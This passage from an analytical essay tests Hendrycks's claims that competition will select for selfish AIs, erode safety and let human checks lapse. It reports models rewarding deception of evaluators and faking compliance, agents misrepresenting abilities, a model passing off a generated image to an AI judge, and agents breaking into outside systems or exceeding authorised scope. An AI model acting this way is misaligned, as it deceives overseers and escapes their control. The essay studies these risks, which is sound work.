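Harris first shows that fitness doesn't have to rise. If every program proposes only one successor, slightly worse than itself, the population gets steadily worse because selection has no alternatives to act on. A program's long-run success depends on what he calls its "lineage exponent", roughly the average growth rate of all its descendants over many generations. Suppose one family doubles every generation, while another alternately triples and stays level. Both grow by a factor of 2 per generation on a simple average, but after ten generations the first has grown 1,024-fold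 and the second only 243-fold.

Harris gets fitness to rise reliably by also assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that will only ever copy itself. Good designs then can't get lost, and he proves that the population's average fitness approaches the highest value any reachable design can have.

This result is quite different from Hendrycks's fitness convergence, though the two sound similar. It concerns how fit the programs are, and they needn't *value* fitness. If people gave computing power only to honest and helpful programs, the population would converge on programs of that kind.

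Harris also considers the case in which fitness is the sum of a program's capability and its skill at deceiving the people who evaluate it. In an invented example that scores each out of 10, the best honest program gets 10, and an equally capable program that is also a perfect deceiver gets 20. If designers can produce the second program, evolution will favor both qualities. Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. In his model, this would remove the advantage of deception but wouldn't actively eliminate deceptive programs.

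Even a population close to its maximum fitness could be unsafe, because one disastrous program might be enough to cause a catastrophe even if nearly all the others are fine. Harris proves that people's expected benefit settles at the level that goes with maximum fitness only if the average harm at each level of fitness has a limit and changes smoothly.

The model gives Hendrycks a clear mechanism for one kind of narrow selfishness. But Harris assumes that deception adds to fitness, and Cowen and Hendrycks would disagree about how much it adds in practice. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs can't adjust their designs in response to how people behave.

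### AIs that depend on people

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask more directly when selection favors AIs that benefit people. In their model, an "aligned" AI spends a fraction c of its resources on serving people, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on copying itself. A family of related AIs can mix the two, and selection favors the mix that grows fastest in the long run.

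Aligned AIs seem bound to lose, since they use resources to help people and their competitors don't. Making people richer or healthier doesn't give aligned AIs an advantage, because every AI family gains from prosperous customers, including families that did nothing to help them. Alignment can survive only if people specifically favor the AIs that help them.

People can help AIs in two ways. In normal times, they may reward an AI with extra resources worth a fraction B of what it usually earns. In each generation, there is also a small probability p that a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits a whole AI family at once, and people can then help restore its members. In both cases, they help aligned AIs with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, people never make a mistake, and if s is one half, they do no better than chance.

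When people offer only restoration and no everyday rewards, the aligned share that selection favors is

f* = p/c − (1−p)(1−s)/r − (1−p)(h_A/h_H)/r

where r is 2s − 1, and any result below 0 or above 1 counts as 0 or 1. The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance against shocks. The next term subtracts the help that people give to self-directed AIs by mistake. The last subtracts the AIs' ability to restore themselves (h_A), relative to what people can do for them (h_H).

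Suppose shocks come in 2 per cent of generations and alignment uses 10 per cent of an AI's resources. If people judge perfectly and AIs can't restore themselves, selection favours aligned behaviour 20 per cent of the time. That share falls to about 8 per cent if people are right 90 per cent of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below roughly 86 per cent. Even with perfect judgment, it falls to zero once AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

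Lo and Zhao show that, with everyday rewards, selection favors full alignment whenever rB is at least c. At the same 10 per cent cost and 90 per cent accuracy, rewards worth 12.5 per cent of an AI's normal earnings would be enough. Paying customers seem able to provide that, which supports Cowen's first idea. But if people can't tell helpful AIs from merely pleasing ones, s falls to one half and no reward is large enough, which supports Hendrycks. Cowen and Hendrycks therefore disagree largely about the value of s, which nobody had measured in 2023.

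Lo and Zhao doubt that good conditions would last. AIs might need fewer resources to restore themselves than to earn help from people, and in the model, selection then switches abruptly from favouring alignment to favouring self-reliance. A growing AI population could also spread people's help too thinly. People might stop checking which AIs deserve help, since checking takes effort and even those who don't check benefit from it. Penalties for bad behaviour work only within a range. Self-directed AIs ignore penalties that are too weak, while penalties that are too strong favour AIs that fake compliance or evade control over those that really comply. Even where some alignment survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline.

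Both models use illustrative numbers, and their results are conditional: whether AIs become selfish depends on how people allocate resources. This is weaker than Hendrycks's claim that AIs will be selfish "by default". The models also don't explore Cowen's second idea, because their AIs don't respond to contracts. The AIs follow the behaviour they inherited, or whatever their code leads them to design, and this determines whether they multiply.

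### Selection in the laboratory

Other researchers have bred AI agents under competition. In the cleanest experiment, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), markets of 20 agents answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

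Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite its prompt "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rules or how they were doing, so they couldn't plan around them.

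Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version with no money, to show what the rewriting does without selection. In each round, they replaced two random agents with altered copies of other random agents. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

| Version | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
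| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral version, about half the rise in the market with fines, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. The model may tend to write more careful prompts when asked for variation. In the Price equation, that part of the change would count as transmission instead of selection. After comparing each market with the neutral version, Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute to selection both falls in the token market and the rise in accuracy in the market with fines, but not the rise in token use there.

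The most interesting result is that accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though nobody had paid for wrong answers as such. Agents that wrote less saved money, but they also skipped the working they needed to get the sum right. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founding agent. These descendants had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

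Pilgrim and colleagues think these cheap, useless agents resemble selfish ones in Hendrycks's sense. The comparison is reasonable in the broad sense of "selfish", since the agents prospered at their customers' expense. They did nothing selfish in the narrow sense, because they didn't resist removal, take money that the market hadn't offered them, or plan to mislead anyone. None of the instructions that Pilgrim and colleagues quote mentions surviving or being copied, so selection changed the agents' behaviour without making them value their own fitness.

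The experiment supports Hendrycks's view that selection can have unintended harmful side effects. It supports Cowen just as well, because the market that penalized mistakes turned the same starting population into accurate and careful agents. Few real customers would keep paying for sums that are wrong nine times out of ten. The token market is a better guide to work that customers can't or don't check, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out.

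Other experiments that Pilgrim and colleagues describe produced behaviour closer to narrow selfishness, but they did so by changing individual systems through reflection or training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Zonghao Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou had language models compete for customers, votes and attention. They trained the models further to win an audience's approval, and the models also behaved more harmfully. Both studies show that competition can reward bad behaviour, but we would expect much the same from flaws in training, and neither study shows selfish systems displacing others in a population.

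Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes used selection in a 2024 study of a game in which agents could donate to one another. The better-performing half survived each of ten generations and gave advice to the newcomers. Under the same rules, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't increase reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Selection might not have caused these changes, because the study had no comparison in which survivors were chosen at random. The rise in cooperation isn't evidence against Hendrycks, because he expected AIs to cooperate with each other and leave people out.

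These experiments can't be used to score what Hendrycks claimed in 2023. They support the weak version, that selection "could" make AIs selfish, which hardly anyone disputed. The stronger version is about the most influential AIs in the world, and about what companies, armies and ordinary users will reward. In the experiments, the researchers chose what to reward in advance. Pilgrim and colleagues got careful agents by fining mistakes and careless ones by charging for words. Both usually cost real customers money, in proportions that no one in these experiments tried to measure.

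## The claim that competition will erode safety

Hendrycks claims that competition has eroded safety and may continue to. Over the history of AI development, he writes, "the fittest models have had fewer and fewer safety properties". His forecast is more cautious: "Competition could continue to erode safety." Because he says only that it "could", the forecast can hardly fail, but the trend behind it can still be scored on whether safety rises or falls. Scoring it is difficult because he never says how to measure safety.

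### What Hendrycks means by safety

Hendrycks argues that people had less oversight of AI at each step from chess programs to chatbots, and that they gave it up because they were competing to build the most impressive models. Engineers could read the explicit rules that Deep Blue followed and check its separate parts one at a time. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, started with only the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself. It could master other games too, but its reasons for a move were much harder to inspect. Large language models then picked up skills that their developers hadn't planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

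He is right that AI systems have lost some of the transparency, modularity and mathematical guarantees they once had. But he knew this history when he wrote, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. It also doesn't show that competition was the cause. Neural networks replaced hand-written rules because they worked better, and a monopolist would have had the same reason to switch.

Other properties don't fit the trend. OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests, whereas Deep Blue had no such safeguard because a chess program didn't need one. Both safeguards and dangers increased between 1997 and 2023, so whether safety rose or fell depends on which we count.

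The same ambiguity affects any test of the forecast. Suppose a new model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests, up from 60 per cent, but its developer can no longer follow its reasoning. Hendrycks could call the loss of transparency erosion, while the developer could cite the higher refusal rate as progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reportedly reasons in a less readable form than earlier models, which counts in Hendrycks's favour on transparency regardless of how well the model refuses dangerous requests.

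### What would have counted against the forecast

At least three kinds of observation by the end of 2026 would have counted against it:

- Leading developers gave up revenue or time for the sake of safety and didn't lose ground to their rivals.
- Published measures of safety improved among the most widely used models.
- Governments passed binding rules that stopped developers from cutting corners.

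Sacrifices by developers are the best test because Hendrycks explains why he expects few of them. He admits there are economic incentives to make models safer, but thinks they "are being outweighed by the desire for performance". In the *Overview*, Hendrycks and colleagues similarly wrote that corporations would face incentives to "prioritize profits over safety".

Binding rules are a weaker test of the claim, because Hendrycks himself recommends regulation. If legislators halt the erosion of safety, his forecast fails, but his account of how competition affects safety could still be right.

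### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best evidence for Hendrycks's claim is a policy change at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to its models' abilities. As PC Gamer quotes it, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

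The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains an argument close to Hendrycks's. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The passage is therefore a forecast by a company with an interest in the matter, and we can't treat it as an observation. But Anthropic changed its policy because of that forecast, and Hendrycks predicted that companies would give up safety commitments for fear of their rivals.

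An appendix to the policy shows that much now depends on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If it finds in March that it is well ahead but doesn't yet have that argument, it must wait. If a rival catches up in June, it no longer has to wait, even if the argument still isn't ready. Anthropic separately promises to match its competitors' safety if all of them have strong protections. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, which commits it to very little.

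In a post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) blamed the state of testing as well as competition. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk of their helping someone make a weapon was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Some of the safeguards Anthropic might have needed later were also beyond any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND had described the strictest of its security standards as "currently not possible". These problems are rival explanations for the rewrite, but incomplete ones, because a company with no competitors could have responded to them by waiting.

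Other revisions loosened the policy in some ways and strengthened it in others. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first put its security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. The 2026 rewrite introduced regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances, and a revision in April gave the trust that helps govern the company the power to request such reviews.

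The verdict also depends on the starting date. When Hendrycks posted his paper in March 2023, Anthropic had no such policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones only after Anthropic published its own. The weakened policy is still an improvement on March 2023, but it no longer contains the central promise it made in September 2023.

The spread of these policies is some evidence against Hendrycks's claim. If fitness means being copied, a safety practice turned out to be fit. Anthropic says that its two rivals followed within a few months, and that some companies later built filters like its own against biological weapons. It had hoped for this "race to the top" when it wrote the policy. But the copying doesn't show that the practice can survive once it becomes expensive. Anthropic describes the cost of its current safeguards as reasonable, but doubts that the cost of stricter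 ones will be.

### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some of their work in 2026. Anthropic disclosed its own delays on 26 October in the prospectus for its planned share sale. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company had delayed the first stage of training a new flagship model by more than a month to protect its models and other secrets from theft. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments after four models reached real computer systems during testing.

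OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so a month is a long time in this market. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. That warning is weak evidence that the measures actually slow those gains, because companies list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

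After the pauses, Artificial Analysis still ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second in September, but that ranking compares models that were already finished. If a company starts training a model a month late, customers will notice only when the model comes out, which may be in 2027. Hendrycks's argument is also about a developer who stops alone. These two companies paused in the same year, so neither clearly suffered the full disadvantage of stopping while its main rival kept going.

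Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect its models, since anyone who stole them would have its main product. OpenAI's summer pause followed an attack on another company, and many firms would have stopped to find out what had happened. These pauses are only modest evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety, because we would also expect them from ordinary business caution.

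Anthropic's plans give critics of Hendrycks less support. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unilaterally. He also reports that the company says it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

### Disclosure and binding rules

The best-known published measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Whether this counts as erosion depends on the baseline, since the 2025 average is well below the 2024 one but close to the 2023 one. The researchers also changed both the questions and the group of companies for the 2025 edition, so its average isn't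 directly comparable with either earlier one. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company could score well by disclosing enough about a dangerous model.

Changes in the law are clearer evidence against the forecast. Anthropic's February post lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as examples of governments starting to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois has since added an audit law, and the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the companies' voluntary policies served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

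These rules make it harder for a developer to stop publishing safety plans. They set fewer requirements for how safe a model must be, so a company can comply with a weak plan. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it can't explain much about 2026. Anthropic wrote in February that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States.

### Do weaker constraints win?

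Hendrycks also writes that AI agents with weak constraints "will generally outperform those with stronger side-constraints". His example is a company that tells its agent not to *get caught* breaking the law, when a more responsible company would tell it not to break the law.

That sentence comes from a story he labels hypothetical, so it doesn't count as a claim by itself. But he makes much the same point in earnest in his introduction, where he writes that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones "who will outcompete the altruistic ones". He gives no date for this claim and doesn't qualify it with "could" or "likely".

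His reason is that an agent with weaker constraints has more options. Suppose a constrained agent can choose from a set of actions S, and an unconstrained one from a larger set L that includes everything in S. If u(a) is the payoff from action a, then

max u(a) over L ≥ max u(a) over S

An agent that chooses well can't do worse by having more to choose from, as long as the payoffs stay the same.

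Loosening an agent's constraints may change how people treat it, because they respond to what it is able to do. A hospital might pay more for an assistant that will never reveal patients' records than for one that weighs the chance of getting caught. The first assistant has fewer options, but its ordinary work is worth more because the hospital can trust it. Whether agents with weaker constraints outcompete others therefore depends on how many customers value a limit and how many want to do what it forbids.

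### The Pentagon dispute

The closest thing to a direct test came in 2026, when a very large customer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), rejected Anthropic as a supplier for insisting on keeping certain limits in its contracts. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*.

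On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from his department's supply chain under two laws. By mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026).

Two courts gave different answers about why Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and his reason affects what we can learn from the episode about constraints. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under one of the laws. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called the decision "unlawful retaliation". If the department was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, the case is weak evidence about whether constrained models lose customers.

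On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the ban under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law defines supply-chain risk more broadly and doesn't require hostile intent. The majority also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the ban.

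*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. If that was the real reason, a military customer selected against an AI system because of its constraints, as Hendrycks would predict. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and was challenging the ruling in mid-November.

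Anthropic's sales still grew very quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second quarter, according to thezvi. These figures imply that revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the ban, from roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter, most of which came before the ban, to roughly $11.6 billion in the second.

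This counts against a strong version of Hendrycks's claim, in which a developer with firmer limits soon loses its place in the market. But it is poor evidence about how much the limits hurt a developer's business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March that the ban left the vast majority of customers unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. Few of those other customers can have wanted autonomous weapons, so the disputed limits did not restrict them.

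Growth this fast would also hide a moderate loss. If the dispute had cost Anthropic 5 per cent of its second-quarter revenue, the company would have grown by about 158 per cent that quarter without the dispute, instead of 145, and no outsider could have told the difference. The third-quarter slowdown doesn't show whether the dispute reduced revenue either. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to rivals' better models, along with customers' complaints about how one of Anthropic's models retains data, and mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

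The test is also flawed because Anthropic was limiting what its customers could do with Claude, whereas Hendrycks was writing about limits on what an agent may do to reach its goals, such as rules against lying or breaking the law. A general who wants fewer restrictions on using a model for weapons may still want one that never lies to him.

### How the verdict depends on the measure

Someone who wanted to prove Hendrycks right or wrong could do so by choosing one row of this table.

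| Measure | Verdict on Hendrycks |
|---|---|
| How well people can inspect a model's reasoning | Right, if the reports about GPT-6 Astra are accurate |
| Anthropic's written promises, from September 2023 | Right |
| Anthropic's written promises, from March 2023 | Wrong |
| Work that developers stopped for safety | Wrong, though only for pauses of weeks |
| Average disclosure score | Unclear |
| Binding rules | Wrong about the trend, but not about competition |
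| The Pentagon's choice of supplier | Right, if the appeals court was right about the motive |
| Anthropic's total revenue | Wrong, but a weak test |

Which AI systems count as "fittest" depends on whether we measure use or spending. Yeni Şafak cites figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, on which open models processed 13 per cent of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. People can download open models and retrain them to remove their restrictions, so the systems with weaker constraints were winning by volume. Yet Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform. Price could also explain the traffic. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and customers may have switched without caring about restrictions.

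The measure closest to Hendrycks's argument is what a developer does when safety would require giving up its lead. Anthropic's stated policy has moved in the direction he expected, because its promise to delay no longer applies in that situation. The situation had not clearly arisen by November 2026, so his forecast about how developers will behave in it remains open.

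## The claim that AI will take over human roles and human checks will lapse

Companies that buy AI systems also compete with one another, and Hendrycks expects this to make them hand over more and more of their work to AIs. In his hypothetical story, people check the AIs carefully at first, but after months or years without needing to correct them, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". If the AIs are skilled enough, companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

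This passage runs together three claims that need different tests:

- Automation: AIs will do more of the work that people do now.
- Lapsing checks: people will stop checking AIs' work as errors become rare.
- Displacement: companies and countries that resist will lose out to those that don't.

Only the claim that some companies will displace others is about selection. A company can automate its accounts, and even stop checking them, without taking customers from another company. Displacement would also select among companies directly and among AI systems only indirectly. If companies that leave their AIs unsupervised grow at the expense of the rest, unsupervised AIs become more common as a result.

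The story doesn't count as a forecast, but Hendrycks makes similar points in earnest. In his abstract, he predicts that competitive pressures "will give rise to AI agents that automate human roles". In TIME, he wrote that people have an incentive to "cede more and more power" to systems they can't reliably control. He gave no dates, so we can score only the direction of change.

### How much work AI does

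The automation claim would have failed if AI's share of the work had stayed flat or fallen. The largest reported increase is in programming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company statements that AI writes at least 75 per cent of new code at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the company's share at over 80 per cent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

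All three companies sell coding tools, and outsiders can't check their figures, but they can examine public code. By mid-2026, Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests to open-source repositories from AI developers and other large organisations. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before it goes into the software. The same methods had found none in early 2024. The true share is probably higher, because many developers leave no trace of the tools they use.

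Use across the whole economy is much lower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reported that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, measured by the same Census Bureau question throughout.

Hendrycks's own Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test what work AIs could take over. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 240 projects, which include animations, floor plans and 3D models. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

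The best rate was 2.5 per cent in October 2025. It has since reached 15.8 per cent, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise probably comes from the set-up. For example, the newer models worked with a second AI that criticised their drafts, which the centre says improved the results.

The index measures ability rather than use, and it leaves out projects that require talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AIs can do whole jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65 per cent on average in October 2026 on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work.

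Even where AI does most of a task, it may not take over the role. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent. The number of developers who reviewed code grew by half from early 2025, because the total number of pull requests tripled.

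The automation claim was therefore right in direction, but the evidence that AI does more work is much stronger than the evidence that it has replaced the people who used to do that work.

### Why automation barely supports the selection argument

A company doesn't need rivals to want cheaper work. It will give a task to an AI when

a + k + pL < w

where a is the price of the AI's work, k is the cost of checking it, p is the chance that an error still gets through, L is what the error costs the company, and w is the cost of paying a person.

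Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $20 to process a claim. An AI does it for $1, and a human check costs $4. After the check, one claim in 125 still contains an error that costs the insurer $1,000, or $8 per claim on average. The total is $13, so the insurer saves $7 per claim by switching, no matter how many competitors it has.

The same calculation can explain why checks lapse. Suppose the check catches 60 per cent of errors. Without it, one claim in 50 would contain an error and the total would rise to $21, so the check is well worth having. If a better AI then makes only a quarter as many errors, the total is $7 with the check and $6 without it, and a cost-conscious manager drops the check. The manager will drop it too early if errors also cause customers harm that the insurer never pays for. Economists call such harm an external cost, and a monopolist can impose it as easily as a competitive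 firm can.

Price limits how much human work robots take over. *What work can robots do?* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

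Hendrycks also expects cheaper systems to spread faster, so he could accept all of this. But then the rise of AI in the workplace can't help us choose between his argument and ordinary economics. For that, we would need a case where their predictions differ. If companies in fiercely competitive industries automated much faster than protected companies with the same costs, that would at least show that competition speeds up automation beyond what the wish to save money explains.

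### Whether people stop checking

The claim that human checks will lapse would have failed if people had kept checking the same share of AIs' work as the systems improved and spread. Agents that take long series of actions barely existed in 2023, so most of the evidence comes from later years.

Some of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which The Greek Courier reposted, compares users with different amounts of experience. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the auto-approve rate was about 20 per cent among users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40 per cent among those with 750 or more.

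That may be because people check the agent less as they come to trust it, or because people who stay for 750 sessions were more trusting from the start. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 to about 9 per cent. Digital Watch reports in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that they did so especially when something seemed unusual. So they still supervised the agent, but by watching it work and stepping in instead of approving every step.

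Anthropic went further in August 2026, when Claude Code stopped asking users for permission by default on most individual and team plans. An automated check now blocks actions that look dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic made the change because users had been approving 97 per cent of the requests, and many seemed to be clicking without reading.

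In an experiment for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary ones. They caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check caught 89 per cent of the same requests. Testers blocked it about 17 per cent of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline happened within a single session, whereas Hendrycks expected vigilance to fade over months or years.

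Anthropic has an interest in these results, since it sells the agent and customers dislike interruptions. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Still, the check that Anthropic dropped doesn't seem to have been very good. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, so they do object when the question is worth their time.

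The change also came from a developer's decision about a default setting, which users can reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more generally that autonomy can be a deliberate design choice instead of an inevitable result of better AI. Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves developers little choice. Anthropic did advertise the change partly on productivity, reporting that developers using the new mode at its business customers produce about 25 per cent more pull requests.

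### What happened to code review

Code review gives a better baseline, because people at companies read each other's code long before AI wrote any of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year, and developers could use AI tools without limit. The table shows the approximate share of pull requests that received each kind of review.

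| Kind of review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | 50% | 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Hendrycks was right about the direction of change here, but it isn't clear that he was right about the reason. In his scenario, people stop checking because the AIs rarely need correction. At this company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. By a rough calculation from these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before but couldn't keep up with the total. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they have too much to review.

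Why people stop checking matters for safety. Losing the checks does limited damage if people stop because errors have become rare, but if they stop because they are overwhelmed, errors may be as common as ever. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. But they note that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

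Open-source projects had a milder version of the same problem. Bodkin and colleagues found that people still reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without visible AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with visible AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally. The review rate did fall for accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent counting only repositories that were active throughout.

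By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for changes with visible AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Fewer comments might mean that the code had improved or that reviewers had stopped reading closely, and we can't tell which from the figures. Some insiders admit to reading less. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

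Other studies of code review seem to conflict. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61 per cent of pull requests by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, although someone may have read them without leaving a comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. Both findings could be true if many AI-written changes get no review and the rest are reviewed carefully.

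Whether automated checks make up for the loss depends on the work. Claude Code's check was far better than people at spotting dangerous commands. But when the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent, almost three times the correct figure of 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model, which a judge could catch only by opening the model.

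### Whether companies that resist lose

The displacement claim would have looked wrong if, by the end of 2026, companies that used little AI had survived and kept their customers as well as similar companies that used a lot. The companies have to be similar because early adopters tend to differ from others even before they adopt AI. At the software company, developers who adopted AI early had been far more productive than their colleagues before they started using it. A simple comparison would have wrongly attributed that lead to AI, and the same mistake could easily happen when comparing whole companies.

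The Census figures suggest that most resisting companies are still in business. By that survey's measure, nearly four in five US firms weren't using AI even after the increase. Closures can't explain much of the increase either. If 18 of 100 firms used AI, closures alone could raise the share to 22 per cent only if about 18 of the 82 non-users closed within eight months, while no AI user closed and no new firm opened. It is much more likely that existing firms started using AI. In the Price equation applied to firms, that change belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term.

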